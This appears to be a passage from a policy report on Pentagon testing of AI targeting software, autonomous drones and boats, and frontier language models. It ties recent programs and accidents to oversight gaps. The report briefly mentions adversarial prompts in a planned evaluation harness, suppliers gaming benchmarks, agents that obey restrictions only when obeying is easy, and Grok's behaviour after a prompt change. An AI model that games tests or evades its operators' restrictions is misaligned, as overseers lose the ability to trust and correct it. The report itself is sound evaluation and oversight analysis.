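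These figures measure speed and staffing. A team could process targets a hundred times more efficiently and still choose the wrong ones. To measure an image model's accuracy, testers need footage with every object already correctly identified, from each kind of terrain and weather in which the model will be used.

The people who label the footage also make mistakes. If they mislabel 5 percent of the objects, a perfect model would score only 95 percent, and a model that had learned to copy their mistakes would score higher. Relabeling old footage can therefore improve both the training and the test.

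NGA has the imagery and the expertise to accredit image models, much as officials accredited the F-35 simulator. But NGA also produced Maven's models, so an accreditation would be more convincing if people outside the development team chose the test footage. The accreditation should also specify the model version and the conditions it covers, because success at finding trucks in summer is weak evidence that a retrained version can find missile launchers in snow.

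Accrediting the image model does not show that the whole platform works. The Sergeant York's makers used proven components and still could not make them work together. Replacing a component raises the same problem. In 2026 the Pentagon moved to drop Claude after a contract dispute with Anthropic. A new language model might draw different conclusions from the same detections, so testers would need to repeat their earlier trials with it.

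### The operational test office

DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 has no chapter on Maven, and Maven is not on the office's oversight list of 173 programs or its lists of evaluation reports and approved test plans. The office may still have assessed Maven, since it identifies three of the approved plans only as classified and could have examined Maven in another year.

Maven seems to fit the office's criteria for the list, which include strong interest from Congress or the department and helping to enable a critical combat mission. Senate appropriators asked the office to report on the Joint Fires Network, a battle management platform that complements Maven, and the office completed two reports in fiscal 2025. The appropriators could ask for the same on Maven.

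Systems that are updated often can still undergo operational testing. The Global Command and Control System – Joint, which like Maven shows commanders a shared map of forces, received several updates in fiscal 2025. A Pentagon test organization evaluated two of them after fielding, with ordinary users and real-world data, at Army and Marine headquarters in the Pacific. Testers go to the users because the program's own test environment does not reproduce the setup at each command.

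The office's results for other systems are a reason not to assume Maven would pass. It judged 4 of 11 systems fully effective in fiscal 2025, and 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. Those systems are not a random sample, but most had supporters who expected them to work.

The AI officer's organization has its own division for testing and monitoring AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the same organization leads the development and adoption of AI across the department. Since August 2025 it has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In 1983, Congress was worried about the control that an official with the same title had over testing.

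### 13,000 targets in 38 days

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026, so at least half of its September users had joined since then. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Breaking Defense reported that Pentagon users were processing 20 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word that a language model handles).

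Accounts of the first day differ on what the software did. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000. AI may not have discovered all of these, because the military mostly uses it to find unknown or moving targets and usually takes fixed sites such as bases from lists that officers have compiled over decades, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons.

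At a hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which is far too fast for one officer to check them all seriously. If 20 reviewers were on duty at all times and split the targets, each would have about 29 minutes per target. Reviewers could also have examined the fixed sites long before the war, so the critics' concern is most serious for targets that the software found during the fighting.

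*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. Using one system saves analysts from copying data between screens, but it also removes a chance to notice an error when two systems disagree.

The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance during the war, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

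### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to an adjacent naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

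Semafor's sources attributed the strike to human error, and Central Command declined to discuss whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The reported findings do not attribute the strike to an AI model. In July critics were still calling on Washington to release them. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the military had violated the laws of war by failing to take all feasible precautions, even if it did not target the school deliberately.

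The strike still matters for testing Maven because a platform that combines data can also spread an old mistake. According to Just Security, the base and the school had been separate since at least 2016, and the building's civilian use was visible in public satellite images by 2026. A Los Angeles Times investigation, as summarized by The Decoder, found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the military's systems were not connected. These failures support the case for a platform like Maven, since software could compare old target records with new images and flag mismatches.

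Better software might not have been enough. Three people told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the target-development platform displayed alerts (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Testers could check both the software and the staff's response to its alerts by seeding a simulated target list with 20 buildings whose use has changed, then counting how many the software flags and how many of those the staff remove before approving a strike.

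### The case for learning through use

Developers can learn things from real use that they could not learn on a test range. Enemy forces hide vehicles in ways nobody anticipated, and local trucks may look like military ones. If analysts report the resulting errors, developers can retrain the model and send out a new version while the information is still useful. The F-35's testers, by contrast, spent September 2023 evaluating software that many units had already replaced.

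Users can also improve how they work with the software. Stanley said that military units rebuild the process Maven gives them. Analysts who have seen the model fail over forests know to look more carefully there. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators will bypass a model if they do not know how it fails, so early experience can help them decide when to trust it.

An imperfect model may also be better than the alternative. When nobody has time to watch a drone's footage, a model that finds half of the vehicles in it is an improvement. That was a good argument for fielding Maven early as an aid to overworked analysts. It is weaker for a platform that proposes targets, because a false label that once wasted a few seconds of an analyst's time can now contribute to an attack. Maven moved from the first use to the second through a series of updates. A rule requiring new approval for each new use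 would have given officials an occasion to ask for stronger evidence.

### Errors that never enter the log

Suppose a day's footage contains 1,000 enemy vehicles. The model draws boxes on 700 of them and on 100 sheds. Analysts confirm all 700 vehicles, reject 90 sheds and wrongly confirm the other 10. The log records 710 of 800 boxes as confirmed, or 89 percent.

An update then makes the model more cautious. On similar footage, it boxes 500 vehicles and 20 sheds, and analysts confirm all the vehicles and two of the sheds. The number of missed vehicles has risen from 300 to 500, but nobody records these errors because the missed vehicles have no boxes. The confirmation rate rises to 97 percent, which makes the update look like a success.

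Retraining can make this worse. If developers train the next version only on confirmed boxes, it won't learn from the missed vehicles and will learn to label some sheds as vehicles.

Strike records have a similar gap. If the missile at Minab hit the coordinates officers had chosen, as the preliminary findings suggest, a record of whether missiles hit their coordinates would count the strike as a success. The error became known because the building was a school and many people died. If a missile destroyed an empty warehouse that analysts had mistaken for a weapons store, the military might never learn of the mistake.

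### The records that would be needed

To measure these errors, the military would have to collect some information that ordinary use does not produce:

| Record | What it would help measure |
|---|---|
| The version of each model in use at the time | Whether an update made performance worse |
| Every box, including rejected ones, with the analyst's decision and the time it took | False alarms and hurried approvals |
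| A random sample of images without boxes, searched by people | Missed targets |
| The source and date of each fact about a proposed target | Reliance on old data |
| False labels that testers have planted in exercises | How often analysts catch mistakes |
| Later evidence of what was at the site of each strike | Attacks on the wrong target |

The operational test office's munitions program already runs the Joint Battle Damage Assessment Repository, which is meant to collect information on all strikes, mainly to check predictions of what weapons will do. In fiscal 2025 its developers connected it to an intelligence database and an Air Force archive of mission reports, and updated it to meet Central Command's needs. Evaluators could use it to study strikes that Maven supported, but they could not use it to identify targets that the model missed.

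The random sample would let evaluators estimate how many vehicles the system missed. Suppose the 300 vehicles that the first version missed are scattered among 100,000 images without boxes, one to an image. If people searched 8,300 of those images, they would expect to find about 25 vehicles, which scales up to roughly 300 missed vehicles, with a standard error of about 60. At 30 seconds an image, the search would take 69 hours, less than two weeks' work for one analyst. Evaluators would need separate samples for snow, forest and other difficult conditions.

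People searching the images will miss some vehicles too. If two analysts work separately and find 20 and 18 vehicles, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24. This assumes that each analyst's misses are independent of the other's. Good camouflage would fool both, so the true number would probably be higher. Testers can check for this by hiding a known number of vehicles in an exercise.

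## Replicator and the rush to buy autonomous drones and boats

In August 2023, the Pentagon set out to field thousands of self-steering drones and boats within two years through a program called Replicator. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who announced it, wanted systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many," according to Bajak's *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023). An analyst can reject a box that Maven mistakenly draws around a shed, but people have less time to catch a mistake by a drone or boat that steers itself.

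Hicks hoped to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Observers estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month against Russia. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon called the systems "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept a higher risk of losing them. An enemy might also have to use up expensive missiles to shoot them down.

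The Sergeant York and F-35 programs overlapped production with testing. Replicator compressed selection, purchase, testing and fielding into 24 months, and its public goal was a quantity and a date rather than a test result.

### What the Pentagon chose and how it tested it

The Pentagon mostly chose machines that companies already made, including several reconnaissance drones and the Switchblade 600, a small missile that circles before diving at a target. It also chose boats and reportedly an uncrewed submarine. The software that would let different machines work together was new. In November 2024, nine months before the deadline, the Pentagon picked seven companies to supply software for autonomy and command. The Army had similarly relied on proven parts when it built the Sergeant York.

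The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for Replicator over three budget years. It spread the money across many products, so Replicator spending alone would not have made any of them a major program or triggered the rule requiring a test report before full-rate production. Any weapons among them still needed the realistic tests that Directive 3000.09 requires. The operational test office's manual for AI took effect only in December 2024, 16 months into the program.

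Defense Daily reported that the command that was supposed to use the systems in the Pacific planned to start testing them in early 2025 and run monthly experiments after that. That left about half a year to find faults, fix them and test the fixes before the deadline.

### What arrived by August 2025

T.S. Allen, who directed the program until a few months before the deadline, said the team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that there were "thousands more on contract," according to DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified. Drones on contract have not yet been delivered, so the program missed its target by the usual meaning of fielding. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reported the more favorable view that the program had been on track when Allen left.

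Supporters also told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys new technology. That may be true but is much harder to check than a delivery count. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by WJBC, blamed software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays for some of the program's setbacks.

Congressional researchers had raised doubts about the first systems' range and their performance in bad weather. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether those systems met the Pacific command's needs. It came out on September 2, after the deadline, and the whole report is classified.

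### Two accidents off California

On June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing a Navy drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on." The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command.

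In July the Navy ran a test to show off the Pentagon's leading drone boats, and one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit it from the side, rode up over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos and reported that rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the two boats. It also identified the drone in the June accident as BlackSea's, but the Navy would not confirm this.

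A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This explanation rests on one anonymous source, though it fits the Navy's account of an unintended command. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software for controlling some of the boats. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

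Tests are meant to find faults, so not every accident in one is a scandal. The Pentagon described the trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach," and nobody was seriously hurt. It is also useful to test what happens when a boat stops without warning, because boats in combat will run out of fuel or take damage, and the ones behind will have to steer around them.

The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of its 16-foot boats a month. If "dozens" means 24, a fault that takes five months to correct will be in 120 more boats. If the fix is a better sensor or a physical switch to disable the engine during towing, every boat will need work.

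Ukraine's success with drone boats was weaker evidence for these purchases than it seemed. According to Reuters, people steer most Ukrainian boats by remote control, and each costs about $250,000. The American boats are supposed to move in groups without human command and can cost a few million dollars each.

### What the Navy changed

After the June accident, the Navy held a safety stand-down, a pause to review safety, and added procedures, but the July collision still happened. By August, the Navy office that buys drone boats was under review because of a series of setbacks. Later that year, the Navy moved its autonomous systems into a new office.

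GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) largely supports that reorganization. GAO had found that changes in leadership and separate offices for ships, submarines and aircraft slowed the Navy's work on autonomy. It recommended building such systems in repeated rounds of design and testing, with user feedback in each, instead of settling every requirement at the start. GAO finished the audit in March 2025, before either accident.

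The new office also changed how the Navy buys its larger drone ships. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), Gassler and Trinque told senators that the Navy had canceled an earlier competition and would stop paying for prototypes, because industry's technology was mature enough. A company that completes demonstrations at sea can now receive a production contract without further competition. In *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026), Ceder reported that the Navy announced contracts in September with three companies for 30 ships, totaling about $1.2 billion.

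Requiring a demonstration before production is better than the Sergeant York's arrangement, which tied each purchase to a calendar date. But the two officials did not explain what counts as success, and a short demonstration can easily make a ship look more reliable than it is. A ship that breaks down on a fifth of its voyages has a 33 percent chance (0.8^5) of completing five in a row.

The boats have had better results in 2026. A Saronic drone boat rescued the crew of a helicopter that went down at sea, apparently the first rescue of its kind (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). In July, the Navy confirmed the first live-fire training exercise with BlackSea's boat (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*), nearly a year after Reuters reported that dozens of the boats were being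 built each month. These events are good evidence that the boats can do useful work, but they don't show how often the boats fail.

### One manager for buying and testing

In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that it had moved all of Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. Hegseth then put that group under a single manager for unmanned systems in a June 29 memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026).

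The manager controls purchases of small and medium drones, most drone boats and the software that coordinates them. The manager also sets safety standards, decides when a system is ready for mass production and oversees operational tests. The manager can halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows, which is a broader power than the operational test office has ever had.

However, Hegseth gave it to the manager responsible for delivering drones quickly, in a memo that calls speed "paramount". The memo assigns no role to the operational test office, and the office has no guaranteed seat on the board that advises the manager. This creates the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove in 1983. Within 120 days of appointment, the manager must prepare a plan that includes "criteria and milestones for production gates". The arrangement could work well if those criteria are test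 results that someone outside the manager's office can check.

Drone Dominance, a separate program for small attack drones, already makes companies compete in a trial before they receive orders, but deliveries have still been slow. By late August 2026, the winners of the first round had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60 percent, and only three of 11 companies had finished delivering, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*.

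### Combat drones with software sold separately

The Air Force is buying jet drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, carrying out strikes, reconnaissance or jamming with little direction from the pilots. It calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Each costs less than about $30 million, roughly a third of the price of an F-35.

The Air Force buys the aircraft and the "mission autonomy" software, which will fly the missions, under separate contracts. General Atomics and Anduril make the two aircraft, and six companies may compete to supply the software. All the software has to follow a government-owned design standard, so that one company's package can run on another's aircraft. This should let the Air Force replace bad software without replacing the aircraft, an option it lacked with the F-35.

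General Atomics and Anduril received development contracts in April 2024, and both prototypes began flight tests in 2025. In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after takeoff in California. The company's test flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed in May with a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. On June 17, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force awarded both companies production contracts. The program's head, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, said the crash had not influenced the decision to choose two companies.

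The production decision therefore followed less than 18 months of flight testing, and the software competition was still open. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI have two six-month rounds to bring their software up to the standard for first operational use. The U.S. Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, according to its announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The announcement describes the aircraft as meeting "rigorous mission requirements" but gives no test results.

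The overlap is less risky than it looks. The Air Force plans to buy at least 150 of these first aircraft by the end of the decade. If deliveries ran at a steady rate from July 2026 to the end of 2029, it would have about 43 by July 2027. The actual number will probably be lower because factories start slowly. The Air Force will pay the full software license fee only if the product gives pilots a combat capability they find useful. The main risk is that the finished software may need equipment the delivered aircraft don't have, as the F-35's new computer shows.

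Buying aircraft and software separately also creates more to test. Two aircraft and three software packages make six combinations. Success in one combination is limited evidence that another will work, because faults can arise in how the products interact. The drone boats had trouble of this kind between their onboard systems and another company's autonomy software. Each software update needs regression testing on both aircraft, and again with the crewed fighters that direct them.

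The program has kept growing. The first production aircraft from Anduril's Ohio factory left the line in July 2026, according to *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026). By September, the Air Force wanted at least 500 CCAs by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). On December 2, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that General Atomics' aircraft had launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay in a test, more than five months after the production contracts.

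### When losing the machine is acceptable

In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the military to treat drones under 55 pounds as consumables and gave frontline commanders authority to buy and test them, SOFX reported. The reasoning is that these drones are cheap enough to lose, so units can find their faults by using them.

This argument holds for the machine itself. Drone Dominance planned a first order of 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. If more testing raised the share of drones that work from 80 to 85 percent, the military would gain 1,500 working drones, worth $7.5 million. A $20 million test program would be a poor way to get them, and the delay might do more harm than the expense. The argument is weaker for a $40 million ship, even if the Navy accepts more risk with it than with a crewed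 one.

A low price also makes testing cheaper. Testers could destroy 200 of those drones for $1 million, less than 1 percent of the order, while destroying 200 F-35s would be far too expensive.

A drone's price has no bearing on the harm it can do to other people. The captain in Channel Islands Harbor would have been in the same danger whatever the boat cost. If one attack drone in 10,000 attacked friendly troops or civilians, an order of 30,000 would produce about three such attacks. Testing for that risk should depend on the weapon's explosive and where people will use it.

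Shared faults are the other exception, because the case for expendable drones assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a commander sends ten drones at a target and each has a 20 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in 10 million. If the drones instead share a software fault that the day's conditions have a 20 percent chance of triggering, all ten fail together one time in five. On average eight drones work in both cases, but sending 100 drones instead of ten would not reduce the chance that the shared fault disables them all.

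The CCA program has some protection against this. When the General Atomics prototype crashed, the Air Force still had a second design. But if both aircraft run software from one main supplier after 2027, a fault in that software could ground both. The contract lets the Air Force buy licenses from any of the six companies, so it could keep a second software package tested and ready, at extra cost.

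Testers need only a few machines to find a shared fault, but they have to fly them in many different conditions. If the software fails when it loses satellite navigation, one flight with the signal jammed could reveal the fault, while a thousand flights in clear weather may never do so. Testers of cheap drones can therefore skip many of the repeated flights that measure ordinary losses and use the time to test how the drones handle jamming, lost communications and nearby drones that stall. Enemy engineers will be looking for the same faults, and they will have plenty of copies to study because expendable drones will come down on their side of the line.

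## Frontier models within 30 days of release: the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a goal of fielding new frontier models within 30 days of their release, compared with the two years Replicator gave the Pentagon to field drones and boats. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and a single one can summarize a report, write software or suggest a plan of attack. The Pentagon's manual and guidebook on testing AI both leave out generative models, so officials were speeding up the purchase of a technology before they had written test procedures for it.

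### The memorandum of January 9

Hegseth set the 30-day goal in a memo to senior leaders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". The office also reports every month on how quickly seven showcase projects put AI into use. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating other software. The agents are meant to handle work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

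Hegseth also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers", in a list that includes "test and evaluation and certification" along with data sharing, security authorizations, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he meant the testing rules themselves, although read literally, the order is to remove obstacles *to* testing.

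A monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, may waive "non-statutory requirements". It cannot waive the Director's approval of test plans for major programs, because Congress wrote that requirement into law. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons and the operational test office's AI manual are the department's own rules, and Hegseth did not exempt them from the board's waivers. The directive has its own, narrower waiver procedure, and Hegseth did not explain how it relates to the board's.

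The board has little testing to waive for a language model that the department rents from a supplier. The manual does not cover such a model, and a rented service never reaches full-rate production. The main remaining requirement is security authorization, which concerns whether a system protects its data.

Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers or report them to Congress. The operational test office must assess waivers of testing requirements in its annual report, so lawmakers may learn of some that way, perhaps months later. The Under Secretary who sets up the board also supervises the AI office, whose job is to speed up adoption, so one official is in charge of both the deadline and the waivers of rules that might cause it to be missed.

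The memo also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use" and tells the department to use models free of supplier restrictions on lawful military applications. Anthropic had wanted contracts to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon dropped its models over the dispute. Supplier restrictions work somewhat like conditions of use. There is a good case that elected governments should set those conditions rather than companies, but Hegseth did not order the department to write replacements.

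### The argument for speed

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what its makers and users intend. No current model is perfectly aligned, so requiring perfect alignment would rule out fielding any of them.

Another argument for speed is that a rival may use new models as soon as it can get them, and a force that plans with last year's model may decide more slowly and less well. Some of its soldiers could die as a result, though no investigator would trace their deaths to the testing delay. Thousands of users can also find faults in a week that a small test team would miss, and suppliers can often correct software quickly. Keeping an older model carries its own risk because newer models tend to make fewer mistakes.

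Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, since its maker might have fallen behind. The lead changes every month or so, so a department that can't switch quickly may be stuck with a poor model.

A hypothetical example shows where the argument is strong. Suppose analysts use a model to write 1,000 summaries a day, and 100 of them contain mistakes. With a new model, there is a 95 percent chance that only 60 would contain mistakes and a 5 percent chance that 140 would. The expected number is 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 140 = 64. Switching immediately, instead of after a six-month test, would avoid an expected 36 faulty summaries a day, or 6,480 over 180 days.

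Suppose the dud also makes a rarer mistake, once in 10,000 summaries, that leads to an attack on the wrong building. Over 180 days it would cause 18 such attacks. With a 5 percent chance of getting the dud, the expected number is 0.9. Switching immediately is worthwhile only if one attack on the wrong building is no worse than 7,200 flawed summaries (6,480 / 0.9).

Hegseth's claim is probably right for most office work but much harder to defend for choosing targets. Yet the memo sets the same 30-day deadline for both.

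### The President's memorandum of June 5

The White House memorandum known as NSPM-11, which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. President Trump told agencies to make frontier models broadly available "without delay". But the President also called for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defined each of these words:

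| Property | Definition in the memorandum | What testers might check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | How often a model summarizes ordinary intelligence reports correctly |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended conditions | Whether the summaries stay correct when reports contain garbled text |
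| Steerability | People can shape its "internal behavior" to pursue given objectives | Whether an agent keeps to a commander's restrictions throughout a long task |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action | How often operators notice an agent's mistake and stop it in time |

The definitions are useful, but they don't set a required level for any of the four. A model is reliable if it performs "as required", so someone still has to write the requirement. The definition of controllability also leaves out how much time operators have to intervene. Patriot crews in 2003 could monitor the system and overrule it, but they had perhaps a minute to do so.

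Steerability is the hardest to test because its definition concerns what happens inside the model, while most tests record only what the model does. An agent may obey a restriction in every trial because the restriction never interfered with its task. Testers would need trials in which breaking the restriction is the easiest way to complete the task.

One clause that could help testers a good deal requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which personnel depend without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce it, a supplier can't replace a tested model with an untested one without their approval. Agencies will have to decide which changes count as material.

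### What the government has delivered

Trump gave the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The Secretary was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks. The methods do not appear to be public as of early December. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so officials may have delivered them on time and kept them classified.

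The memorandum also calls for an AI test range for national security uses. A plan for computing facilities, due by September 3, was to include the range, but the range itself has no deadline and depends on money from Congress. Testers could use it to try agents on realistic military networks without risk to real ones.

DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA has also taken a key role in a voluntary federal program for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not identify the participating companies. Such a program could make the 30-day goal more realistic if it gave military testers early access. If they got a model a month before release, they would have 60 days with it instead of 30. Under earlier agreements described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic and OpenAI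 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before public release. However, the agreements did not require test results to be public and did not include every frontier developer.

The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, has added models more slowly than the 30-day goal. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT and other models would soon follow. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, went live on August 31, almost nine months after the portal opened. Adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model already on the portal, so later versions of these models may arrive faster.

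Much of the wait was spent on what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, calls "months of security testing". Both products cleared Impact Level 5, which Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes as the highest authorization for handling sensitive but unclassified data. That standard covers the environment that holds the data, so a model can meet it and still give a logistics officer the wrong fuel requirement.

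Almost 1.7 million people had used the portal by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). A fault that produced one seriously wrong answer per thousand users each month would therefore produce about 1,700 a month.

### Who is available to test

The AI office's Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove barriers to adoption. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which draws on GAO's October audit. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports.

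The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, or 126 for each of the three. Officials thought the total was probably higher, so the real ratio may be worse. However, the division doesn't test every system itself. The AI office has a separate testing division, and the military services and agencies are responsible for applying the principles.

GAO therefore asked ten services, agencies and commands about one use of AI each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after fielding, and four had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The Air Force told GAO that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' models. The Marine Corps could not use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified systems. Ten examples are too few to show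 how common these problems are among the 378, and most of the answers date from summer 2025, before Hegseth's strategy.

Coordination was also weak. The council where these organizations share advice on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Twenty-nine of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished in April 2026. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

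### The evaluation software the Pentagon wanted

Better software could let a small staff test more models. On March 11, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave companies 13 days to propose an "evaluation harness", software that runs any supplier's model through the same tests and scores the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) identifies the project as MYSTIC DEPOT.

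The government wanted software that would take in new models automatically and test them on both classified and unclassified networks. The software would simulate poor communications and give each model hostile instructions meant to trick it. Companies also had to propose tests based on government work and explain how they would stop suppliers from gaming them, for example by obtaining the questions and training a model on the answers.

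The best part of the request is that the software has to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together, and testers must check whether the team does better than either. Many evaluations of language models measure only the model. As in the earlier vehicle detector example, such a test can't reveal that people did better without the model.

According to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026), the companies must also establish what a good score is. That would begin to fill a gap in the Pentagon's written rules, none of which includes a pass mark. But a company that sells the harness shouldn't decide how many mistaken targets are acceptable. The company can show officials how well experienced staff do the same job, and officials can then set the standard.

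The request is good evidence that in March, two months after Hegseth set the 30-day goal, the government still lacked what it was requesting. A harness can rerun thousands of written questions overnight, but trials with people take longer. If the harness makes routine tests quick, testers can spend more of the 30 days watching staff use the model.

### Testing a model that has no single task

A vehicle detector has one job, but users decide what a general-purpose model does, and they may think of a new use the day after testing ends. Average scores are even less informative for these models than for the detector that missed ambulances. A model that answers 97 percent of questions correctly on each of 49 tasks and none on the fiftieth still averages 95 percent. If the fiftieth task is recognizing protected sites such as hospitals, a targeting officer could not tell from the average that the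 model fails at it.

Officials can deal with this by approving each use of a model rather than the model itself. They might allow a model to draft travel forms after a brief check, but require separate evidence before anyone uses it to compare possible targets. The planned framework under section 1533 could work this way.

The supplier can also change the product after the test. In 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler after an update to its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf cited this as a warning about dropping independent tests. Changing a few lines of text can have large effects even if the model stays the same, so an approval should identify the version of the system prompt as well as the model.

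Connecting a model to tools changes the risk again. A person can notice a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent may act on its own mistake and then build on the result. If an agent has an independent 1 percent chance of error at each step, it will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 61 percent of the time (0.99^50). Some errors will be harmless, and a good agent may correct others, so testers have to run the whole task with the tools connected.

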